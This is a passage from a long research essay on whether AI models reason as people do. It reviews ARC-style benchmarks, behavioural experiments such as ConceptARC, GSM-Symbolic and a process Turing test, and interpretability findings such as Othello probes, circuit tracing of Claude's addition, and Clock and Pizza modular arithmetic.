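People who believe that no gap is permanent can point to the speed of recent progress. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years and ARC-AGI-3 about five months, and Astra beat people at the skill where the test's designers had expected machines to stay behind. But the easiest gaps close first, so the remaining ones are those that have lasted longest. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 but gained none for memory storage, and rapid progress elsewhere is only weak evidence that memory will improve too.

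The rival view is that developers solve tests without creating the general ability behind them. Vakde's tiny network supports this view. So does *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025), which describes a program that needed no training. The program kept a map of the screens it had seen and explored its options systematically. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in an early version of ARC-AGI-3, far more than the leading language models of the time. Blind exploration can't explain Astra's result, because it wastes moves and Astra used half as many as people did. But Astra's first score on Artificial Analysis's general index was 61, the same as its predecessor's, despite the eightfold gain on ARC-AGI-3. If that gain had come from a large increase in general ability, it should have shown up on the index too. Artificial Analysis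 has since rebuilt the index, and by early November Astra was two points behind the leader, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Models have also scored near zero on each new version of ARC when it came out, as one would expect if their success on the previous version had been narrow. But the designers look for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, which partly explains the low starting scores. In a better experiment, researchers would choose new tasks by how hard people find them, without trying them on any model, and then test a system whose training had finished beforehand. A score close to the human average, in a format unlike anything Astra had practised, would be strong evidence of general ability. A score in single digits that rose quickly once developers had seen the format would favour the view that its abilities are narrow. The three-month trial on the job would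 provide a similar test of memory, provided that nobody retrained the model or rewrote its harness during the trial.

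## Behavioural experiments on whether models solve problems as people do

Doing well on tasks in an unfamiliar format would be evidence that a model has a general ability, but the score wouldn't show how the model found its answers. To learn that, researchers need other evidence, such as the rules the model states, the mistakes it makes or the order in which it acts.

### The same answers from different methods

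In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised a problem for Turing's proposal to judge a machine by its conversation. An engineer could in principle give the machine a dictionary that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation up to that point. The machine would then pass the test by looking up its replies, which isn't what people usually mean by thinking.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He imagined a machine whose programmers had written out every sensible conversation that fits into an hour of typing. Whenever a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine converses as well as its programmers, but Block considered it about as intelligent as a toaster because they had done all the thinking beforehand.

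The obvious objection is that the list would be impossibly long, as it would be for a Chinese room that stored whole answers. Block replied that he was refuting a definition, and a logical possibility was enough for that. The objection matters more for real models. A network with 100 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, so it can't hold a reply to every question and must use methods that cover many cases at once.

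But such a method may still be a shortcut that works only under the conditions of its training. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays often did worse on images from hospitals they hadn't been trained on. The networks could also identify which hospital an image came from, which helped with the diagnosis because pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others.

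Knowing how a model solves problems helps forecasters predict how it will do on problems outside the test, which its score doesn't measure. If the model uses the same method as people, forecasters can also draw on what psychologists know about where people succeed and fail. But a method doesn't have to be human to be reliable. A calculator, for example, does arithmetic reliably without working the way people do. Evidence that models think differently from people is therefore not, by itself, evidence that their progress will stop.

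### What a score can distinguish

Suppose a model scores 77% on a test, and it either used the rules that the test's designers intended or relied on shortcuts. A model using the intended rules might score anywhere from 60% to 95%, because it can still make slips, and one using shortcuts might score anywhere from 50% to 90%. If every whole percentage in each range is about equally likely, the probability of scoring 77% is roughly 1/35 with the intended rules and 1/40 with shortcuts. The likelihood ratio is 1.14, so the score is almost no evidence of which method the model used. A longer test would measure the model's accuracy more precisely, but 77% would still fit both hypotheses. A problem on which the two methods would probably give different answers, like the twelve-digit sum, is much more useful.

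The comparison between people and machines also has to be fair. Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in 2020 that researchers should distinguish performance from competence as carefully in machines as they do in people. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar, and a machine may likewise fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Firestone recommended giving both sides the same limits. For example, image-recognition networks confidently name patterns that look like meaningless static to people, but the networks have to choose from a fixed list of names, while a person can say "static". When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the networks' labels, people tended to pick the same ones as the networks, so at least part of the apparent difference had come from the form of the test.

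### The rules behind correct answers

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell, 2025) is the most detailed study of this kind for language models. It tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles from 2023. The puzzles have the same form as those in ARC-AGI-1 but are simpler, and each tests one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each model had to produce the finished grid and state the rule it had used. The study compared the results with records of people who had solved the same puzzles as pictures.

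When the models received the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour, o3 got 77.1% right on its first attempt, compared with 73.0% for people, 66.0% for Gemini and 60.2% for Claude. When the models received pictures instead, o3 scored 5.6%, and Gemini and Claude scored slightly lower. Letting o3 write and run Python programs raised its score on pictures to 29.2%, probably because it could use standard image-processing software.

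The researchers then sorted the stated rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the concept that the puzzle was meant to test. An unintended rule fits the examples but uses something else, and a wrong rule doesn't fit them. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude stated that rule. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the arbitrary number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This fitted all the examples but led to a wrong answer on the test grid. o3 proposed removing the smallest objects, which didn't fit the examples.

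The shares below are for correct answers on text, with Python available.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People (pictures) | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because some of people's rules were unclassified (last column). It would be 9% if those rules resembled the others, and 26%, almost the same as o3's, if all of them were unintended or wrong. The second case is unlikely, but the true difference may be smaller than 20 percentage points.

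The study's main conclusion is that accuracy overstates the models' abilities on text and understates them on pictures. Counting intended rules for all the puzzles, including those with a wrong final grid, gives these totals, again with Python available:

| Model and format | Correct grids | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57% |
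| o3, pictures | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, pictures | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, pictures | 6.9% | 14.4% |

The conclusion holds for all three models on pictures, where they often found the right idea but misread the grid's size or put an object slightly out of place. It holds on text for o3 and Gemini but not for Claude, which stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced the right grid. This is partly because the scoring rejected some correct grids that were in the wrong format. Accepting them would raise Claude's accuracy to 59.2%.

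A stated rule is also imperfect evidence of how a model found its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the model's own grid, right or wrong, in over 90% of cases, but a model could still produce the grid in one way and then write a rule that fits it. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people, too, give plausible but false reasons for their own choices. Each model also tried a smaller set of puzzles three times, and its three rules fell into the same class on only about 55% of them.

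The comparison is also weak by Firestone's standard because the people saw pictures and the models saw digits, and nobody has tested whether people given only digits would start sorting colours by number. This difference in format could also explain why people's rules more often mentioned objects and models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values. Beger and colleagues reply that they are rejecting an inference others had made, that high scores on the digit version prove humanlike abstraction. Their evidence is good enough to reject that inference, but it is weaker evidence about what models would do if they could see as well as people.

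Across all 16 concepts, there was no significant correlation between what was hard for people and what was hard for models. On puzzles about removing clutter, people scored 89%, while o3, given the puzzles as text and allowed to use Python, scored 46.7%. On puzzles about counting, people scored 61% and o3 scored 80%. If people and models used the same method, they would probably struggle with the same puzzles, apart from differences in how they see or draw the grids.

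All three models date from 2025, and later models may do better on both counts. In a preliminary test of the newer GPT-5.2, the same group replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". The model's average score fell from 79% to 65% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Swapping the symbols doesn't change the logic of the puzzles, so the drop suggests that some of the original score depended on familiarity with the digits. However, the model kept most of its ARC-AGI-1 score, and the drop may have occurred because a grid of punctuation marks is harder for a model to read.

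Pictures may no longer be such a handicap for models either. In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) made 200 grid puzzles based on familiar things such as melting ice or rings dropping onto a post. They report that pictures helped models with puzzles that depend on recognising a shape, such as a cat, although the models still did worse than people overall.

### Ten attempts at the same rule

A solver that has understood a rule should be able to apply it repeatedly. ConceptARC has only three test grids for each set of examples, so a solver with only a partial rule can easily pass. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) released 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. They built the puzzles with a program and checked them by hand. They tested only models that anyone can download, which are weaker than the best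 commercial ones.

The best of these models, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. If it had had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of the puzzles. If it had either fully mastered each rule or missed it completely, it would have solved all ten on 63.5%. The actual 23% lies between these figures, so the model seems to have learned some rules well and others only in part.

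Under the strict criterion, a single careless slip also fails a whole puzzle. A model that knew the right rule for two-thirds of the puzzles, but had a 10% chance of a slip on each grid, would complete all ten grids on 23% of puzzles, which matches the observed share. People make slips on such grids too, and without human results it is hard to say how far below people the model is. But slips can't be the whole explanation, because such a model would solve at least one grid on only 67% of puzzles, and Qwen did so on 93%.

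Mondorf and colleagues also compared the patterns of activity inside the models as they read the examples. Puzzles that needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar patterns even when the grids looked different. In Qwen, the patterns for two puzzles with the same operation were more alike than those for two with different operations up to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure fell only to 72% when the researchers compared puzzles that looked alike. This suggests that the model represents something more abstract than the colours in the grids, even though its answers are unreliable. But the finding is only a correlation, and the researchers haven't shown that the model uses these patterns to solve the puzzles.

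They also trained a much smaller network, with 18 million parameters, on the new puzzles alone. It solved all ten grids for 2% of the puzzles when given three examples of each, and for 58% when given 24. Much of its inconsistency therefore came from having too few examples. People usually manage with three, so they learn more efficiently.

### Knowing a rule and using it

Marina Mancoridis and colleagues introduced the term "Potemkin understanding" in 2025 for success that only looks like understanding. In one of their examples, a model correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that it didn't. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand in a limited number of ways, so a student who answers a few well-chosen questions correctly has probably understood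 the idea. If models misunderstand in other ways, the same questions could show much less about what they understand.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied this idea to 400 of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Besides solving the usual test grid, each model had to do five more things with the rule:

- write a program that carries it out;
- decide which of five pairs of grids follow it;
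- make up a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the usual test grids. Two Chinese models solved 63% and 73%. But the five models passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58% of puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, the figure was 1% to 8%.

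Some of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passed each task 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five on only 59% of puzzles. The tasks also ran in separate sessions, so the model had to work out the rule afresh each time, while a person would normally remember it. GPT-5.4 passed all five on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were common to both runs. Beger and colleagues also report an inconsistency that is harder to explain this way. Models often contradicted their own rule even when they had written a correct program for it.

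The comparison with people is mostly an assumption. The group checked that at least one colleague could solve the usual test grid of each new puzzle, but didn't study how people do on the five extra tasks. Many people who can solve such puzzles couldn't write the program, and some might repair a broken pair badly. The low scores on new puzzles are good evidence that the models' grasp of these rules is fragile, but we don't know how much firmer an ordinary person's grasp is.

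### Changing the problem

Researchers can also change a familiar problem in a way that shouldn't matter. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics questions. They turned the questions into templates and filled in new names and numbers, calling the result GSM-Symbolic. Most models' scores fell a little when the numbers changed. They fell much further, by as much as 65%, when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. In one question a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

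Critics replied that many of the smaller drops could have been due to chance, and that some new versions had larger numbers, which made the sums harder. The newest reasoning model in the study also lost much less accuracy than the weakest models. The researchers didn't test people, who can also be misled by irrelevant information. In a famous French study from about 1980, teachers told children that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. Most of the children calculated an answer. The kiwi result shows that those models relied partly on the usual form of a school question, as children evidently do.

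Another group at Apple, led by Parshin Shojaee, made puzzles longer instead. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy was high with a few discs but collapsed to zero as discs were added, even when the researchers gave the model the correct procedure. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more.

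In the best-known rebuttal, Alex Lawsen pointed out that the study counted some failures unfairly. Another of the study's puzzles, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, was impossible at the larger sizes. The Tower of Hanoi takes 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves for *n* discs, so 15 discs take 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens per move, the answer would be about 330,000 tokens long, several times more than the models could write. When Lawsen asked for a short program that printed the moves, models produced one.

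This explains the failures on the largest towers but not on those with about ten discs, which need 1,023 moves and roughly 10,000 tokens. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments later in 2025. With the impossible cases removed, models solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs, but they still had trouble with towers of about eight discs. A small error rate could explain much of the trouble with towers. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete the 255 moves for eight discs without a mistake about 8% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten discs almost never. People who had to recite a thousand moves without a physical puzzle would presumably fail too. A long, exact task tests reliability well, but on its own it can't show whether a model lacks the method or makes mistakes in applying it.

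### A Turing test for process

In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans From Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) recorded what solvers do on the way to an answer, which none of the experiments above did. Their Process Turing Test consists of 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology. They collected usable data from 97 people and 50 full runs each from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models used the same web pages as the people, but saw them as a series of screenshots and replied with instructions to click or type.

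Each task gives one measure of performance, such as accuracy, and several measures of process. In a gambling task, the process measures include how often a player stays with a deck of cards after winning and switches after losing. In a memory task, they include whether the player remembers the first and last items best, as people usually do. In a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning, they include how long the player keeps using the old rule.

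On 13 of the 30 tasks, the models' performance didn't differ significantly from people's. The researchers trained a classifier on each task to distinguish people from models and measured its success by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen person a higher "human" score than a randomly chosen model. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. On those 13 tasks, the average AUC was 0.88 with process measures and 0.55 with performance alone.

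The 0.55 result is close to guessing almost by definition, because people and models performed similarly on these tasks. The main finding is the 0.88 result, which shows that models with human-level scores still behave in recognisably different ways from people. It doesn't show how deep the differences go. One task asked players to click on every picture of a certain object, and the measures included the order of the clicks. A program that works from screenshots might click in an unusual order without reasoning unusually. A similar classifier could probably distinguish expert from novice chess players, although both are human. Three of the four researchers also work for a company called Proof of Human, which presumably benefits if such tests work.

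### Training models to behave like people

Models may behave differently from people only because they haven't been trained to behave like them. Marcel Binz and colleagues tested this with Centaur, described in *Nature* in 2025, by further training a 70-billion-parameter language model on more than 10 million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' specialised models did. It also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's story or structure. They presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

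Critics replied that a model can predict people's choices without making them the way people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall a string of 256 digits, while people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some experiments, or replaced them with an order always to give the same answer. Centaur still often predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models, which suggests that it was using patterns in the sequence of choices and making little use of the instructions. The usual test also makes prediction easier, because Centaur receives a real person's choices so far and has to predict only the next one.

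Rmus and colleagues made Centaur play whole games by itself. Because it handles only text, they used three of their tasks: the gambling and card-sorting games, and one in which players pay to uncover information before they decide. They also trained other language models in two ways. The first simply taught a model to predict each human action. The second added a penalty for process measures that differed from people's:

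total loss = action loss + λ · Σ *w*ₖ · [(*f*ₖ − μₖ)/σₖ]².

Here *f*ₖ is the model's value for process measure *k*, μₖ and σₖ are the average and standard deviation among people, *w*ₖ is the measure's weight, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. For example, if people choose the same deck again 40% of the time, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a model that does so 60% of the time is two standard deviations away and gets a penalty of 4 for that measure, before weighting.

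The table gives the average difference, in standard deviations, between each system and people, and the share of the system's runs that a classifier labelled as a person's. The last two rows are averages over models of five sizes.

| System | Difference from people | Mistaken for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.65 | 20% at most |
| GPT-5 | 1.36 | 20% at most |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.07 | 20% at most |
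| Centaur | 0.44 | 44% |
| Trained on actions | 0.40 | 42% |
| Trained on actions and process | 0.22 | 66% |

The improvement was mostly limited to what the researchers had trained. When the classifier used process measures from the same game that the penalty had left out, the last system passed as human 39% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on actions alone. When the systems played a game they hadn't been trained on, the figures were 20% and 17%. Centaur did better than either on a new game, perhaps because it had learned from so many experiments. So training can make a model reproduce the human habits that researchers choose to measure, but it seems to add them one at a time. If the models had acquired something like the process that produces these habits in people, they should also have shown the habits they weren't trained on.

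A very different experiment also found little transfer. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used AI researchers' published papers as a record of how each researcher approaches problems. A model read a researcher's earlier papers and then had to reason about that person's newest topic as he or she would. On a five-point scale measuring how far the model shared the researcher's basic assumptions, Llama 3.1 scored 3.03 without the earlier papers and 3.02 with them. Giving it papers by the same person on the new topic raised the score to 3.55. However, a small language model assigned the scores, and the introduction to a scientific paper is a polished argument that may reveal little about how its author thought.

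### Shared mistakes

Some of the mistakes language models make may be clues to how they solve problems, and some of these closely resemble human ones. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found in 2022 that models, like people, are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. But models learn from text that people wrote, mistakes included, so a model could reproduce the results of a human bias without having the mechanism that causes it in people.

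Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tried to separate the two. They gave 12 models a choice between a standard product and a better, more expensive one, and varied the situation. In one version the buyer has earned a treat, and in another it is an ordinary purchase. People are more willing to pay for quality when they see a purchase as a pleasure. A recent theory explains this by attention. If *q* is a product's quality and *p* its price, the buyer values it at

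*a* · *q* − *b* · *p*,

where *a* and *b* are the amounts of attention the buyer gives to quality and price. Thinking of a treat should raise *a* relative to *b*. The theory therefore predicts that the buyer will choose the better product more often, and also that the choice will respond more to changes in quality and less to changes in price.

All 12 models made the first change, and on average they chose the better product more than twice as often in the indulgent situations. The other two predictions mostly failed. Sun and colleagues could test them on ten models, with five kinds of situation each, and only 26% of the combinations changed in both of the predicted ways. Chance alone would produce 25% if each change were equally likely to go either way. This is a good example of models sharing a human bias without its supposed cause. But the experiment compared models with a theory of human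 choice rather than with people who faced the same products, so if the theory is wrong about people, the results are weak evidence about whether models resemble them.

Other mistakes look unlike people's. In 2023 Tom McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, although the steps were identical. People also read likely sentences more easily, but someone patiently counting letters would be affected much less. One would expect this result from a system trained to predict text.

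Grid puzzles are a promising way to test whether models make the same mistakes as people. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people, who solved 80% to 90% of them within three attempts. People often made the same mistakes, and sometimes five or more drew the same incorrect grid. Suppose that 20% of the wrong answers to a puzzle are the same grid. A model that misreads the examples as people do might draw that grid in about 20% of its wrong answers, while one that fails for unrelated reasons might do so in 1%. One match would then favour the first explanation by a likelihood ratio of 20, and matches on two independent puzzles would favour it by 400. The puzzles would have to be new, since a model could have been trained on people's wrong answers to old ones. Researchers would also have to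 exclude mistakes that any sensible learner would make from the same examples.

### Results that would count either way

| Experiment | Would favour a shared process | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the rule behind an answer | Given the same format, models and people state the intended rule equally often and depart from it in similar ways. | Models' rules depend on accidents of the format, such as which digit stands for red. |
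| Change a problem | The changes that confuse people confuse models about as much, and other changes have no effect. | A change that people would hardly notice lowers only the models' scores. |
| Ask for several uses of one rule | Success at one use predicts success at the others as well for models as it does for people. | Models state a rule correctly and then break it much more often than people do. |
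| Record the steps | Models match people on a new task, using measures that nobody trained them to match. | The match disappears when the task or the measures change. |
| Compare wrong answers | On new problems, models make the particular mistakes that many people make. | Models' mistakes depend on how common the right answer is in text. |

No single result would be decisive. The first column doesn't require a model to be good at anything, since a system that solved problems as people do would probably also share their poor memory for digits and trouble with long sums. In each row, people and models also have to take the same test in the same format. This is still uncommon, because most researchers who altered or extended a problem tested only models on the new version.

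## Evidence from inside the models

In the behavioural experiments, researchers had to infer a model's method from what it wrote or clicked. They can also record every number a neural network calculates between question and answer, change some of them and run it again. Neuroscientists can do very little of this with a living human brain. Interpreting the numbers is harder, because there are billions of them and nobody chose their meanings.

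### Probing and intervening

One of the clearest small examples comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million games, written only as lists of moves. They gave it no board or rules, yet it almost always predicted a legal next move. It might have done this by tracking the discs, or by learning which moves tend to follow which.

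To find out, the group used a probe, a small separate program that learns to read a particular fact from a network's activity:

1. Run the network on many games and record its activity at one layer after each move.
2. Label each recording with the true state of a square: black, white or empty.
3. Train the probe to predict the label from the recording.
4. Test the probe on games it hasn't seen.

The probes got about 2% of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter for the same kind of probes on an untrained network.

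A successful probe is weak evidence on its own, because a network may contain information that it doesn't use. An expert could work out the time of day from the shadows in a photograph, even though the camera didn't use the time to take it. A flexible probe can also calculate some of the board itself from traces of the moves. The comparison with an untrained network helps with this second problem but not with the first. Mondorf and colleagues found similar patterns of activity for grid puzzles with the same operation, but the network may not use those patterns either.

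Li's group therefore adjusted the network's activity until the probe read a slightly different board, for example with one disc flipped, and then let the network finish its calculation. Its predictions fitted the edited board, with an average of about 0.1 mistakes per position, compared with 2.7 without the edit. If the network didn't use the board, its predictions should still have fitted the old position. The edits worked even for positions that no real game could reach, so the network can't simply have remembered them.

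A failed probe is weak evidence too. Li's group had little success with linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activity. In 2023 Neel Nanda, who now leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, and two colleagues found that linear probes are very good at detecting whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, though they can't directly detect whether it is black. The information had been there in a simple form, but Li's group had looked for the wrong categories.

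### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Nobody can list in advance everything that a large language model might represent. Anthropic's researchers therefore developed circuit tracing, which looks for representations without labels and then for the connections between them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The procedure has four steps:

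1. Train a second network to imitate the model's activity using 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at once. Features are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons, which often do several unrelated jobs.
2. Label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One might respond to Texas, and another to numbers ending in 6.
3. For a particular question, calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. This produces a graph, which the researchers cut down to its strongest links.
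4. Suppress or swap the features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the main path in the graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found a shortcut working alongside the two-step path.

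For 36 + 59, the graph contained two parallel paths. One combined "near 36" with "near 60" to estimate a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute the sum's exact last digit, 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method never carries a 1, and it gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. Here the estimate was off by 3.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for this longer exchange contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to add and learned to explain addition by separate processes, and that its explanations imitate those in its training text.

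Like Claude, people memorise single-digit sums and seem to have separate abilities for approximate and exact arithmetic. In 1991 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a patient with brain damage who could no longer tell that 2 + 2 = 5 was wrong but could still reject 2 + 2 = 9. Adults also use methods other than carrying, such as solving 36 + 59 by adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1. But schools don't teach Claude's method of working out a rough estimate and the last digit in parallel, then combining them.

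People's reports of their own thinking can be just as wrong. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many then explained why they had chosen it. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, cite this experiment and conclude that human introspection is genuine but mostly limited to slow, step-by-step thought. Someone who adds 36 and 59 in columns can report carrying the 1, because she did it as a separate step, but not how she remembered that 6 + 9 is 15. Claude produced 95 without writing any steps, so it is fairer to compare its addition with how she remembered that sum.

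The tracing has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the questions they tried, and they chose their published examples from those. The second network imitates the first imperfectly, and the method does not explain how the model moves information between positions in the text. The addition example shows that this mechanism exists in one model, but not how common such mechanisms are.

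Researchers have described addition in other models differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark report that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they give causal evidence that the helix matters for addition and subtraction. If a helix turns once every ten numbers, a number's angle on it gives the last digit and its height gives the approximate size, so this could be another description of Claude's two paths. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models of this kind do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb. All three descriptions might be partly right.

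### The same answers from different networks

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small networks can learn it in at least two ways. Both begin by placing each number *a* on a circle with *p* positions, at the point

E(*a*) = [cos(2π*a*/*p*), sin(2π*a*/*p*)].

The Clock algorithm adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. These add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2.

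The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two points,

½ · [E(*a*) + E(*b*)].

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, and each answer has its own line, so the lines divide the circle like cuts through a pizza. On a clock, 8 and 6 make 2, and their midpoint lies towards 7 o'clock. 1 and 1 also make 2, and their midpoint lies at 1 o'clock, on the same line but on the other side of the centre. For numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line and so gives no information about the answer. A network can compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

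The algorithm a network learned depended on details such as its width, and often changed abruptly as the researchers varied them. Networks using either algorithm can get every sum right, so checking their answers wouldn't show which one they use. Examining their outputs more closely might, because a Pizza network tends to be less confident when adding numbers that are nearly opposite each other.

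McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reply in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both networks use the same method at a more abstract level. The method resembles identifying a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each circle gives an approximate clue by favouring some of the possible answers, and the right answer best fits all the clues together.

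They also prove that a network needs surprisingly few circles. Suppose that it uses *m* circles with randomly chosen spacings to add numbers on a clock with *n* positions. If

*m* > [2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1],

then with a probability of at least ρ, the right answer will beat every other by more than δ times the highest possible score. With ρ at 0.9 and δ at 0.1, five circles are enough for a clock with 59 positions and nine for one with 5,900. The number of circles in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the size of the clock.

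Both groups can be right, because they describe the same networks in different amounts of detail. McCracken and colleagues compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that search in the same order but store their data differently. Similarly, at a coarse level, Claude and a schoolchild both work out the last digit of a sum and something about its size, but at a finer level only the child carries. So a claim that a model and a person use the same process needs to specify the level of detail at which they match.

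Zhong's networks had a tidy method. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares a tidy network with a messy one. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so a single picture shows the network's entire behaviour. Researchers can also draw the activity of each internal neuron as a picture. One network, which draws a skull, evolved on Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose pictures they liked and a program varied them. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull.

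The evolved network built the skull from meaningful parts such as symmetrical halves, and changing a single connection could open or close the mouth. The trained network's neurons mostly showed fragments, and changing its connections tended to distort the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call its representation fractured, because it splits one concept into separate copies, and entangled, because changing one feature also changes unrelated ones. They suggest that large models may have the same fault, for example by using one mechanism for arithmetic in physics and another for arithmetic in calculus. If so, models might do worst where training data are scarce, including at the frontier of research.

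Fractured representation is only a hypothesis for large models. A network that learns a single fixed picture gains nothing from reusable parts, whereas a language model has to add in thousands of contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found some reuse in Claude. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence against complete fracture, but it covers only one small piece of arithmetic. The shortcut alongside the Dallas–Texas route also suggests some duplication.

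### Predicting orbits without gravity

The Othello results encouraged many researchers to think that a network that learns to predict data well also learns the structure that produced the data. Dehaene and colleagues cite a similar 2024 result by Adam Karvonen, who found that a network trained on written chess games represented the board and the opponent's playing strength.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues have found less encouraging cases. In 2024 they trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models' directions were almost all valid, but the street map implied by their routes contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, forcing the models to find detours, one model's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

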